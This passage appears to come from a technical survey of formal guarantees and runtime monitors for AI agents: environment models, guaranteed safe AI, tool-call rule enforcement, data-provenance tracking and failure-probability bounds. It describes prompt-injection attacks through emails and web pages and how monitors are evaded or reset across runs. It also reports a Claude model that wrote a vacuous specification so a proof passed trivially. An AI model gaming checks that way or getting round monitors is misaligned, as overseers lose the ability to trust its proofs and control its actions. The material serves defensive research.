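That description is an interface model, which covers only what the software does with each call, for example that "send" delivers the file to the given address and nowhere else. Engineers can check this against the program's code. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar model for an AI that translates programs from one language to another, where the environment consists of the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. An interface model takes little work to build and can be very accurate, but it supports only claims about what happens at the interface. It can support "no confidential file goes to an outside address" but not "no competitor learns our prices", because an employee may forward a file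 that the agent sent internally.

For irreversible harms, the most defensible approach is to combine an interface model of the tools with worst-case sets for people and text. Probabilities make sense where occasional failures are tolerable and someone has counted failures under similar conditions. Simulators are most useful for finding failures that the written model should have included.

### Observations that no equation predicts

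The file agent's rule works whatever the files contain, because the checker uses labels and addresses, not the files' contents. A camera-based controller, however, has to use the content of its images. If the camera could produce any image in any position, the network could give any steering command, and no proof would succeed. The environment model therefore has to restrict which images can appear in each state.

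ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use an image generator for their taxiing aircraft. Joined to the controller, the generator gives a function from the distance p and the heading error θ to a steering command. A verifier can bound that function over a region of positions and headings without considering every combination of pixels. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images contained no wet runways, the proof does not cover a reflection on wet asphalt, even when p and θ are well within the verified region.

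The other approach leaves out the images and measures the error of the estimates. Engineers record images at known positions, compare the network's estimates with the truth, and let the model return any estimate within the observed error. Suppose the steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.7p̂ − 0.4θ̂,

where p̂ is the estimated distance in metres and θ̂ the estimated heading error in degrees. The aircraft settles where it is heading straight and this formula gives zero. If p̂ is always 2 m too high, it settles 2 m to one side of the centre line. If θ̂ is also 5 degrees too high, that adds 0.4·5/0.7 = 2.9 m, so the aircraft taxis 4.9 m off centre while the controller's own estimates call for no correction.

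This calculation assumes that the error persists. If the errors varied at random from one image to the next, they would largely cancel, and the aircraft would stay near the centre. But a worn marking or a long shadow can cause the same error in every image for many seconds. A published average error doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a perception model has to represent both the size of the errors and how they are related over time.

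Future errors can also exceed the largest error seen in a test. If 10,000 independent test images all have errors below 2 m, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images will have errors above 2 m. At ten images a second, that still allows one error above 2 m every five or six minutes.

The same options exist for a language agent that reads web pages, emails and tool results. Its designers can assume that any text may appear, generate plausible text with another model, or measure how often the agent misreads real text. The first option gives the strongest guarantee, but designers can prove only some claims this way. If an invoice may contain any amount, nobody can prove that the agent pays the right amount. But a payment tool capped at $500 a day provably bounds the daily loss, because the cap doesn't depend on the invoice.

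Measured error rates are harder to rely on for text than for images of a runway, because the author of a web page may be trying to mislead the agent. An agent that misreads 1% of ordinary invoices may misread nearly all of those that an attacker has written to deceive it. The error rate depends on who wrote the text, so the environment model has to include the attacker.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make an explicit environment model a requirement for powerful AI. Their position paper, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

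- A world model, their term for an environment model, describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system or its outputs against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

They argue that only single-decision guarantees are possible without a world model. For the file agent, the world model is the table of calls. The specification requires that no file outsiders can open contains confidential text, and the verifier checks that the rule preserves this condition.

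The evidence can be a proof or a probabilistic bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof or bound short enough for people to read and check. They consider only the top three levels strong. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much remains untested. At level 9, it gives a proven bound on the probability of failure. Ordinary testing and automated attacks rank below these levels.

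Writing the specification can be as hard as modelling the environment. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and a substitute that is easy to measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. If the file agent could edit labels, it could satisfy "no file labelled confidential leaves the company" by removing a confidential file's label before sending it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining safety for the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For instance, "the car hits nobody" is easier to formalise than "the camera software recognises every pedestrian".

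### Objections and replies

The main written objection comes from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, so their conclusions about the world are only as reliable as the symbols' description of it. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

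Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on this approach, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be imprecise and still sound. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. This answers the demand for exact prediction, but someone still has to show that the temperature stays below 50. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model moves the problem because the people who build it must then convince others that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on listing threats directly.

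The dispute is clearest for machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that a safety check could instead test whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, which is easier. Comparing each viral protein with those on the surface of human cells would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

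That check over-approximates the set of dangerous viruses, so the reply works for infection, but the check doesn't cover every way DNA can do harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert sequences directly into a cell, without a virus. Narrowing the question makes a proof more realistic but leaves more harms for other safeguards to address.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 98% for 20 steps and 82% for 200. The formula is useful only if someone can justify ε with evidence about the real environment.

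Their second reply is that an AI can carry out complicated harmful plans only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so a good enough model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a sound model must cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one that does. The third reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can examine them. That is an advantage over an unexplained pass rate, but the assumptions may still be false.

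Dickson also expects any guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if a simple backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to show that the backup can still recover after the next step or two, much as the predictive safety filters do. Monitoring software can also switch to the backup when something happens that the model doesn't allow. For the file agent, stopping is a good backup until it sends out a confidential file, after which it has no good backup.

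Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid scientific knowledge, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Language agents fall between these cases. Their conversations are as open as a chatbot's, but the software they act on can have an interface that engineers understand completely.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

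The largest public test of these ideas is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show advanced AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

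The plan has changed considerably. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million meant for training specialised AI systems into open-source tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, while letting the first round finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to model how medicines reach patients.

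The applications now centre on cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. ARIA (2025) said it chose this area partly because feedback is faster in information technology. There was also a precedent in an earlier American programme, where components with machine-checked proofs, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

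The environment is also easiest to describe in cybersecurity, because programs already have a formal meaning. The change of plan therefore leaves Dickson's objection about the physical world largely untested. Proofs about software still depend on assumptions about the hardware and what attackers can do, but those assumptions are far narrower than the ones needed to model a hospital or a power grid.

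### Operating domains

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have established that it is safe, such as dry motorways in daylight. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply the idea to language agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They divide the domain into five parts: the physical surroundings, the quality of the sensors, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. Outside the domain, all guarantees that depend on it no longer hold, even if the agent can physically continue.

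The paper's example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed, all without disturbing anyone's rest. Three layers check the robot's plan, each when the information it needs becomes available.

The user layer works before the robot has observed anything. It can reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes an active camera through a bathroom. The operational layer works once the robot has sensor data. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there, and it allows the dim corridor to Room 12 only at reduced speed. It can also limit which tools the robot may use and how long it may act before the next check. The functional layer works while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of the robot's arm as it hands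 over the water.

The layers form a chain of assumptions and guarantees. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees that the robot is within its domain and below a speed limit, which the functional layer assumes when it rules out collisions. If moved furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this upward and the robot makes a new plan.

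Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the chain with three layers that keep their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that all three do is then at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Using assumed probabilities that each layer succeeds once the earlier ones have, they calculate it as 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. But the example also assumes that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, which limits the probability to at most 0.83 and so contradicts the 0.857. The paper wrongly gives 0.83 as a lower bound.

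Bensalem and colleagues argue that no safe design can have fewer than three separately certified layers, because the information arrives in this order. The order is a good reason to check at several times, but they go too far in dismissing proofs made before the robot moves as either simulations or worst-case bounds too cautious for practical use. The cruise control proofs in ARCH-COMP are worst-case proofs finished before the car moves, and they cover a controller that drives normally. Such a proof can't establish that the real car is in the assumed starting set and has the assumed brakes, so those assumptions do need to be checked on the spot.

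A person or program also has to detect when the agent leaves its domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models, without a dedicated checker, missed 12% of requests outside their domain, and 71% when the requests had been altered to deceive them. For the file agent, ordinary code can do some of this checking by comparing the current tools and sharing settings with those in the environment model before each call, and stopping the agent if they differ. The code can't detect a mislabeled contract, so someone has to check the labels separately.

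## Enforcing rules on tool calls

The file agent's proof holds for any language model because the model only writes text, and ordinary code, called a monitor, decides which calls go ahead. The monitor converts the text into a call with a tool name and arguments, then checks the call against a set of rules and its own record of the run so far. It passes the call to the tool only if the text forms a valid call and the rules permit it.

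Such a guarantee doesn't depend on the model being honest or capable. Engineers have to show that the monitor decides correctly for every call it could receive, and that no call can bypass it. Nobody can yet prove that guards such as TS-Guard decide correctly, because they are language models themselves.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's actions and stopping the program. He described the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and, for each state, lists the permitted actions and the state each one leads to. The rule "send nothing after reading a confidential file" needs two states. In the first, the agent may read and send. Reading a confidential file moves the automaton to the second, where the agent may only read,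 and the monitor stops the run if the agent tries to send.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that is always broken at a definite moment, and later actions cannot repair the violation. The monitor has to recognise that moment from the actions so far and the one the program is about to take.

"Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because the reply may always still come later. With a deadline, each violation happens at a definite time, but stopping the agent at the deadline doesn't produce a reply. A monitor that can also act by itself could send a standard reply just before the deadline, though delivery would still depend on the mail server.

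Secrecy is hard to enforce for another reason. An email reveals something about salaries if it would have been different with different salaries. Checking this requires comparing two runs, but a monitor observes only one. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all outgoing email once the agent has read the salary list. The file agent's rule works this way, but such a rule also blocks emails that reveal nothing.

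A monitor also can't enforce a rule about facts that never reach it. It can restrict payments to accounts on a list, but it can't ensure that no payment goes to a fraudster, because that depends on who controls the accounts.

### Deriving rules from hazards

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules to enforce with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This is a method from aviation and other high-risk fields for finding harm that arises from interactions between a system's parts.

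Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending emails. A user adds an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague concerned, giving the appointment as the reason. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs all three tools for its job.

The designers start by listing everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. For each person, they write down what that person values, what losing it would mean, and which agent behaviour could cause the loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one rule is that details of an event may go only to people attending it. Another rule requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event, because colleagues value timely news. Doshi and colleagues then sort the permitted and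 forbidden flows into four groups: flows to block, flows that must happen, flows that need no approval, and flows that the user must confirm.

Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention one strict privacy rule, which forbids all email once the agent has listed the events. Combined with the rule on notifying attendees, it would prevent the agent from ever changing an event after looking at the calendar. A monitor that checks only the current call would permit the change and then block the required email. The induction argument fails here because the agent has no permitted action left.

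Designers can look for such conflicts before deployment. Doshi and colleagues described the tools, data labels and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that sent private data in an email. With the rules, it found no leak and confirmed that the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The search doesn't cover longer sequences, and they left for future work a monitor that enforces the rules on real tool calls.

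### Rules on triggers, order and state

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent tries to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user for approval. The monitor can also stop the run or carry out a fixed action. It can instead ask the language model to reconsider, but then the result depends on the model again.

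Wang and colleagues tested a simulated household robot on ten categories of hazardous instructions. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. They wrote the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the result doesn't show how many hazards a designer would overlook. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

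For agents that write and run code, the rules flagged more than 90% of the risky programs. These rules search the source code for patterns, which works better for some risks than for others. They flagged three of 25 programs in the side-channel category, which covers flaws that leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code and kept a simulated car within the law in five of eight traffic scenarios.

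Many rules concern the order of calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about which calls, with which arguments and results, must come before a given call. For example, a rule might allow a customer service agent to open an order only after looking up the user's identity, and only if the order belongs to that user. The transcript may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database through functions that the tool's developers supply.

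Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of the run and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that passes this check keeps the record compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules.

This check would catch the conflict in the calendar rules. Once the agent has listed the events, changing one would make it impossible to satisfy both rules, so the monitor would reject the change. But the solver checks only that some continuation complies, and that continuation may depend on future calls returning particular results. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because a later call could close it. If the agent finishes without making that call, Agent-C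 ends the run with an error and the file stays open. A control-invariant set is a stronger requirement because it guarantees that a safe action is available however the environment responds.

Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data. In a shop where staff and other customers edit the same orders, the assumption holds only if the database locks the order between the check and the call.

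A proof about a rule covers the formula, not the written policy it was translated from. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts the original method or any method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check whether the card exists or who owns it, so the refund tool has to check both.

### Proved policy code with a model at its input

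*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a request such as "the agent cannot email addresses outside the company" into a policy written as a Python function. The model also lists conditions that the function's inputs and outputs must meet. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets these conditions for every input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its code.

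At run time, the function needs arguments, such as the list of recipients. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract them from the agent's text, and the proof doesn't cover this step. If the model misreads a recipient, the function works as proved but checks the wrong address. For instance, in the example in VeriGuard's own prompt, the text names one recipient without giving an address, but the expected output includes an address that appears nowhere in the text. A monitor can avoid this problem by taking the recipients from the arguments of the call that the mail tool will receive.

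A language model also writes the conditions, so Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to confirm that the conditions express what the user wanted.

In tests on four types of attack from the ASB collection, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler guard that asked a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, so the tests don't show that the proof added any security. The agent did complete more of its legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, 63.3% compared with 40.2%.

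Much of that difference probably comes from what happens after a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses under attack:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
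| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

As in the tests of TS-Guard, feedback helps the agent finish its task, but the agent can ignore it. Combining feedback with blocking the call stopped every attack without reducing the number of completed tasks.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only tool names treats an email address the same way whether it came from the user or from a stranger's message. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks the difference. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.

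Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document that Bob requested in an email. The program finds the email, has the second model extract the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Bob. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. The instruction can still change the extracted name, so before sending the document, the interpreter checks the labels to see whether Bob may read it.

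CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this protection, while an undefended agent completed 84%. It is poorly suited to tasks like "do what this email asks", because writing the program requires reading the email.

Most agents have no such separation. Tool results go straight into the prompt, and everything the model writes afterwards may depend on them. If the monitor assumes that all of it does, a single web page makes every later call untrusted, and the agent can hardly do anything. Doshi and colleagues describe two ways around this in later work. One is to hide tool results behind variables, so that the model can pass a document along without reading it, as in FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers published in 2025. The other is to pass a label on only when the labelled text seems to have influenced the output. The second approach blocks less, but its guarantee depends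 on how accurately influence is estimated.

All of these systems need correct labels. Doshi and colleagues write that people either assign labels by hand, which takes considerable effort, or use software that infers them unreliably. They propose that every tool come with a declaration of what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such declarations for its own tools, but somebody has to check them for tools from an open market.

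### Contracts with conditions before and after a call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract with a precondition that must hold before the tool may run, and a postcondition that the result must meet before the software adds it to a record of trusted facts. In one example, a weather tool returns a temperature but not the humidity its contract requires. ToolGate discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and tries another weather tool.

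Liu and colleagues sketch a proof by induction over the steps of a run. They assume that the record starts consistent and that the contracts are sound, meaning that adding an accepted result keeps the record consistent. It follows that the record stays consistent throughout the run. They also conclude that every accepted result satisfies its postcondition, but this is true by definition, since ToolGate accepts only results that do.

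The substantive claim is therefore the assumption about the contracts, and the conclusion applies only to the record. The record could still differ from the files, accounts or calendars it describes. To get an outcome guarantee, engineers would have to add a soundness condition that links the real situation to its abstraction.

The postcondition also comes too late to prevent harm, because the tool has already run. Discarding a weather report is harmless, but if a payment tool sends the money and returns an incomplete receipt, the record shows no payment, and a second payment tool may send the money again. If an action can't be undone, only the precondition can protect against harm.

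Liu and colleagues measured reliability, not safety. They used three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses live tools. With contracts, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% without them. Preconditions rejected 17.6% of the calls, and postconditions rejected another 11.8% after the tools had run. The success rate fell to 46.2% without the postconditions and to 52.5% without the preconditions.

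### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

The following table compares the share of tasks that agents completed with and without monitoring.

| System | Agent and tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot, safe tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| VeriGuard | Claude Sonnet 4, under attack | 89.0% | 85.1% |
| VeriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash, under attack | 42.1% | 63.3% |
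| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail service | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5, airline service | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains are hard to interpret. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an unmonitored agent fails if it breaks a rule to give the customer what they asked for. The figures don't show how many of these cases the monitor prevented. VeriGuard's results come from tasks under attack, where an undefended agent often works on the attacker's goal. Without an attack, Gemini completed 61.7% of the tasks and Claude 99.8%.

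Some of the gain is probably real, because a rejected call signals to the agent that it skipped a step. Without Agent-C, the open model Qwen3-32B followed the retail policy in only 38% of tasks. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in every task, and its completion rate rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. The average time per task also rose, from 333 to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues also ran 17 retail tasks in which the user tried to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but produced the forbidden result in 29% of the tasks without Agent-C. With Agent-C, the rate was 0%.

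### Proving the framework for every possible action

These systems prove properties of the rules or of the method of checking them. The framework, the program that passes the model's output to the tools, can still contain a mistake. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework itself, without assuming anything about how the model chooses its actions.

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against stated conditions. The proof represents the language model as a method with no body that returns a value of type Action. Because the verifier has no code to examine for this method, it must allow for every value of that type. Anything it proves therefore holds whether the model's actions are helpful, random, or chosen with knowledge of the rules to get around them.

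At each step, the framework is in a state s and receives an action a. It produces a boundary event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. If it rejects the action, the event has no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that must hold at every step, for every sequence of actions.

Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one is simple enough to prove that it always obeys the policy. The concrete one follows the framework's actual workings. They then prove three facts that link the two:

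1. The starting states match.
2. Whenever the states match and the concrete version takes a step, the abstract version can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states match as well.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

By induction, every run of the concrete version corresponds to a run of the abstract version with the same actions. The abstract version satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions, so the concrete version does too.

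They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents as graphs of steps. Its interface for the proof has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read only files inside a chosen folder, call only tools on a list, and take only up to a maximum number of steps. Enforcing that maximum requires memory, so the state includes a step counter. Dafny checked each path through the graph in at most 2.5 seconds and can compile the verified code to Python.

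The guarantee applies to a running agent only if every external effect passes through this interface, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover effects that reach the outside through a direct Python call or a fault in the operating system. They also state that the proof covers the concrete description, which omits timing and parallel processes, and not the running Python program.

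Even inside the interface, the guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. PocketFlow's policy checks that a tool is on the list but doesn't describe what the tool does. If the list includes an email tool, the proof doesn't cover who receives email. A designer could add a rule on recipients, because the method allows conditions on arguments. The method can't enforce a rule that emails be truthful, because that depends on what their text means.

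Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and one trial shows how a proof can succeed without proving anything useful. Moon and Varshney supplied a template of safety properties that didn't fit their second test agent, which retrieves documents. When the model could see the agent's code, it left the field for the sensitive effect empty, so the rule about that field held trivially. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks. When the model had to write the property without seeing the code, it used another field as a stand-in, which gave the rule something to check.

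Moon and Varshney compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, and argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. This holds for the effects the interface covers. But a more capable model may be better at finding an effect the designers left out, or at doing harm with permitted actions, so the safety of the whole system still depends on the model's capability.

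### Limits that need a running total

Suppose a rule permits every transfer under $1,000. The monitor applies it without error, and the agent makes 200 transfers of $999 each. The transfers total $199,800, and none of them breaks the rule.

To limit the total amount the agent sends, the monitor has to keep a running total, S. It permits a transfer of x dollars only if S + x ≤ L, where L is the limit, and then adds x to S. The condition S ≤ L is therefore an invariant. With L = $5,000, the agent can send five transfers of $999, and the monitor blocks the sixth.

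The guarantee depends on how the monitor tracks the total. If the payment service doesn't answer, the money may or may not have moved, so the monitor should add the payment amount to the total before sending the request and subtract it only after confirming that the payment failed. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. If ten agents each have their own total, they can send $50,000 together.

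A rule language must also be able to express the total. Agent-C's ordering rules relate only one or two calls at a time, so the sum of all earlier transfers would have to come from the payment tool's own data. AgentSpec lets developers write the condition as a Python function that receives the whole run so far and could add up the transfers. That total would reset to zero at the start of each run.

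### Safeguards that forget between runs

Some agents work unattended for long periods, repeatedly picking up tasks from inboxes and issue trackers, carrying them out and storing notes. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that common safeguards reset their state at the start of each round, while the agent's notes and task list carry over. Harm can therefore build up in stored data that the safeguards don't connect from one round to the next.

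A better model inside the safeguard doesn't necessarily solve this. Wu and colleagues prove that a monitor must raise the alarm equally often during an attack and during ordinary work if everything it observes within the runs is equally likely in both cases. Resetting alone doesn't make the two cases indistinguishable, because the stored notes may still contain a clue. If they don't, only evidence from outside the individual runs can help, such as a record that the same request has already been rejected.

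A risk score that carries over between runs and fades with time is a weak remedy over a long period. Suppose a serious warning sets the score to 0.9, each quiet run multiplies it by 0.8, and the monitor blocks risky work while the score is above 0.5. The block ends after three quiet runs, when the score reaches 0.46, whether the agent operates for ten runs or ten thousand.

Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, which permanently stops the score from fading once the system breaks a definite rule, for example when a stored note gains a higher level of trust without a signed authorisation. A model's suspicion still fades if the system broke no such rule, and authorised work with serious consequences doesn't raise the score at all. These two limits keep ordinary work from gradually shutting the agent down.

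In their tests, attacks through the state that persists between runs succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of cases against the other defences and in 0.1% against LoopHarness. Without an attack, the agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks. Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions stays below a constant, however many runs there are. The proof requires that every irreversible action pass through LoopHarness and that a final check have a minimum chance of detecting the violations that fixed rules miss. The constant is above zero, so the bound doesn't exclude a single disastrous action.

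### Harmful combinations that nobody has listed

A running total works when designers know what to add up. In scientific research, two database searches may each be routine but together point towards a dangerous experiment, and nobody can list all such combinations in advance. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge each proposed call together with all earlier ones. They report that this caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences missed by a monitor that judged each step separately.

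The result shows that the history contains useful evidence, but the judge still missed more than a fifth of those sequences. Because the judge is a language model, its detection rate on the test set does not guarantee anything about new sequences.

SciTrace also carries warnings from one stage of a research project to the next, so that a concern about the original idea is still visible when the agent runs experiments. Swaminathan and colleagues tested the two parts separately with Qwen2.5-72B. Judging calls in context raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%, while carrying warnings forward raised it only to 79.2%. Using both raised it to 92.5%.

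### General-purpose tools

Removing a tool prevents an effect only if no other tool can produce it. An agent without a tool for deleting files can still delete them if it has a shell, because a shell runs arbitrary commands. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell reduces their guarantee to whatever the shell allows.

A monitor can inspect the text of each command, as AgentSpec does with Python code, but many different commands can have the same effect. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given effect.

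Designers can replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that runs a project's tests and another that formats its code. Doshi and colleagues favour single-task agents for this reason, and accept that such agents can do less. The narrow tools also need checking, because tests are programs, and an agent that can edit them can change what they do.

If the agent needs a shell, it can run in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks the network and gives access only to a copy of the files. The rule then applies to every command, whatever its text. But the guarantee depends on the operating system. Moon and Varshney point out that people audit sandboxes but don't prove them correct, and they mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

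Other tools can be just as general. A browser logged in to the storage service can delete files through the service's web page, and a message to another agent can have any effect that the other agent's tools allow. Designers therefore have to check every remaining tool for each effect they want to exclude.

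## Adding up failure probabilities over many steps

A monitor made of ordinary code can apply its rule correctly every time, but if a guard is a language model or a controller relies on a camera, the most anyone can establish is that each step is safe with high probability. If all we know is that each step of a 1,000-step run fails with probability 0.001, the share of runs without a failure could be anywhere from 0% to 99.9%.

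### From one step to a whole run

Let pₖ be the probability that step k fails. If we add these probabilities over all T steps, we count every failing run at least once, and more than once if several of its steps fail. Therefore

P(at least one step fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual steps. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. If each step fails with probability 0.001, the risk over a 20-step run is at most 2%. Over 1,000 steps the sum reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the risk.

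If failures at different steps are independent, the probability of a clean run is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing and failures are independent, the probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But the steps of a run share a model, a history and an environment, so independence is rarely a safe assumption.

Two faults can give each step the same failure probability but leave very different shares of runs without failures. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps, and each step makes one call to a server. If one run in 1,000 starts with a corrupted settings file that makes every step fail, each step fails with probability 0.001, and 99.9% of runs have no failures. If instead the server rejects every thousandth call it receives, and each run starts at a random point in the server's count, each step again fails with probability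 0.001, but every run contains exactly one failure.

An exact formula uses conditional probabilities. Let qₖ be the probability that step k is safe, given that all earlier steps were safe. Then

P(clean run) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

whatever the dependence. With the settings file, q₁ is 0.999 and every later factor is 1. With the server, the factors shrink as the run goes on, and after 999 accepted calls the next one is certain to fail.

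The formula also shows when per-step success probabilities can be multiplied. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that a run of T steps has no failures with probability at least (1 − α)ᵀ if each step fails with probability at most α given no earlier failures. A failure rate averaged over all runs doesn't establish this condition. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an unreliable environment model, (1 − ε)ⁿ, needs the same condition.

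For two steps, the risk of at least one failure is p₁ + p₂ minus the probability that both fail. For three or more steps, measuring how often each pair fails together helps, but it isn't enough to determine the risk. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together in 27% of runs. At least one step fails in 73% of runs in one case and 96% in the other.

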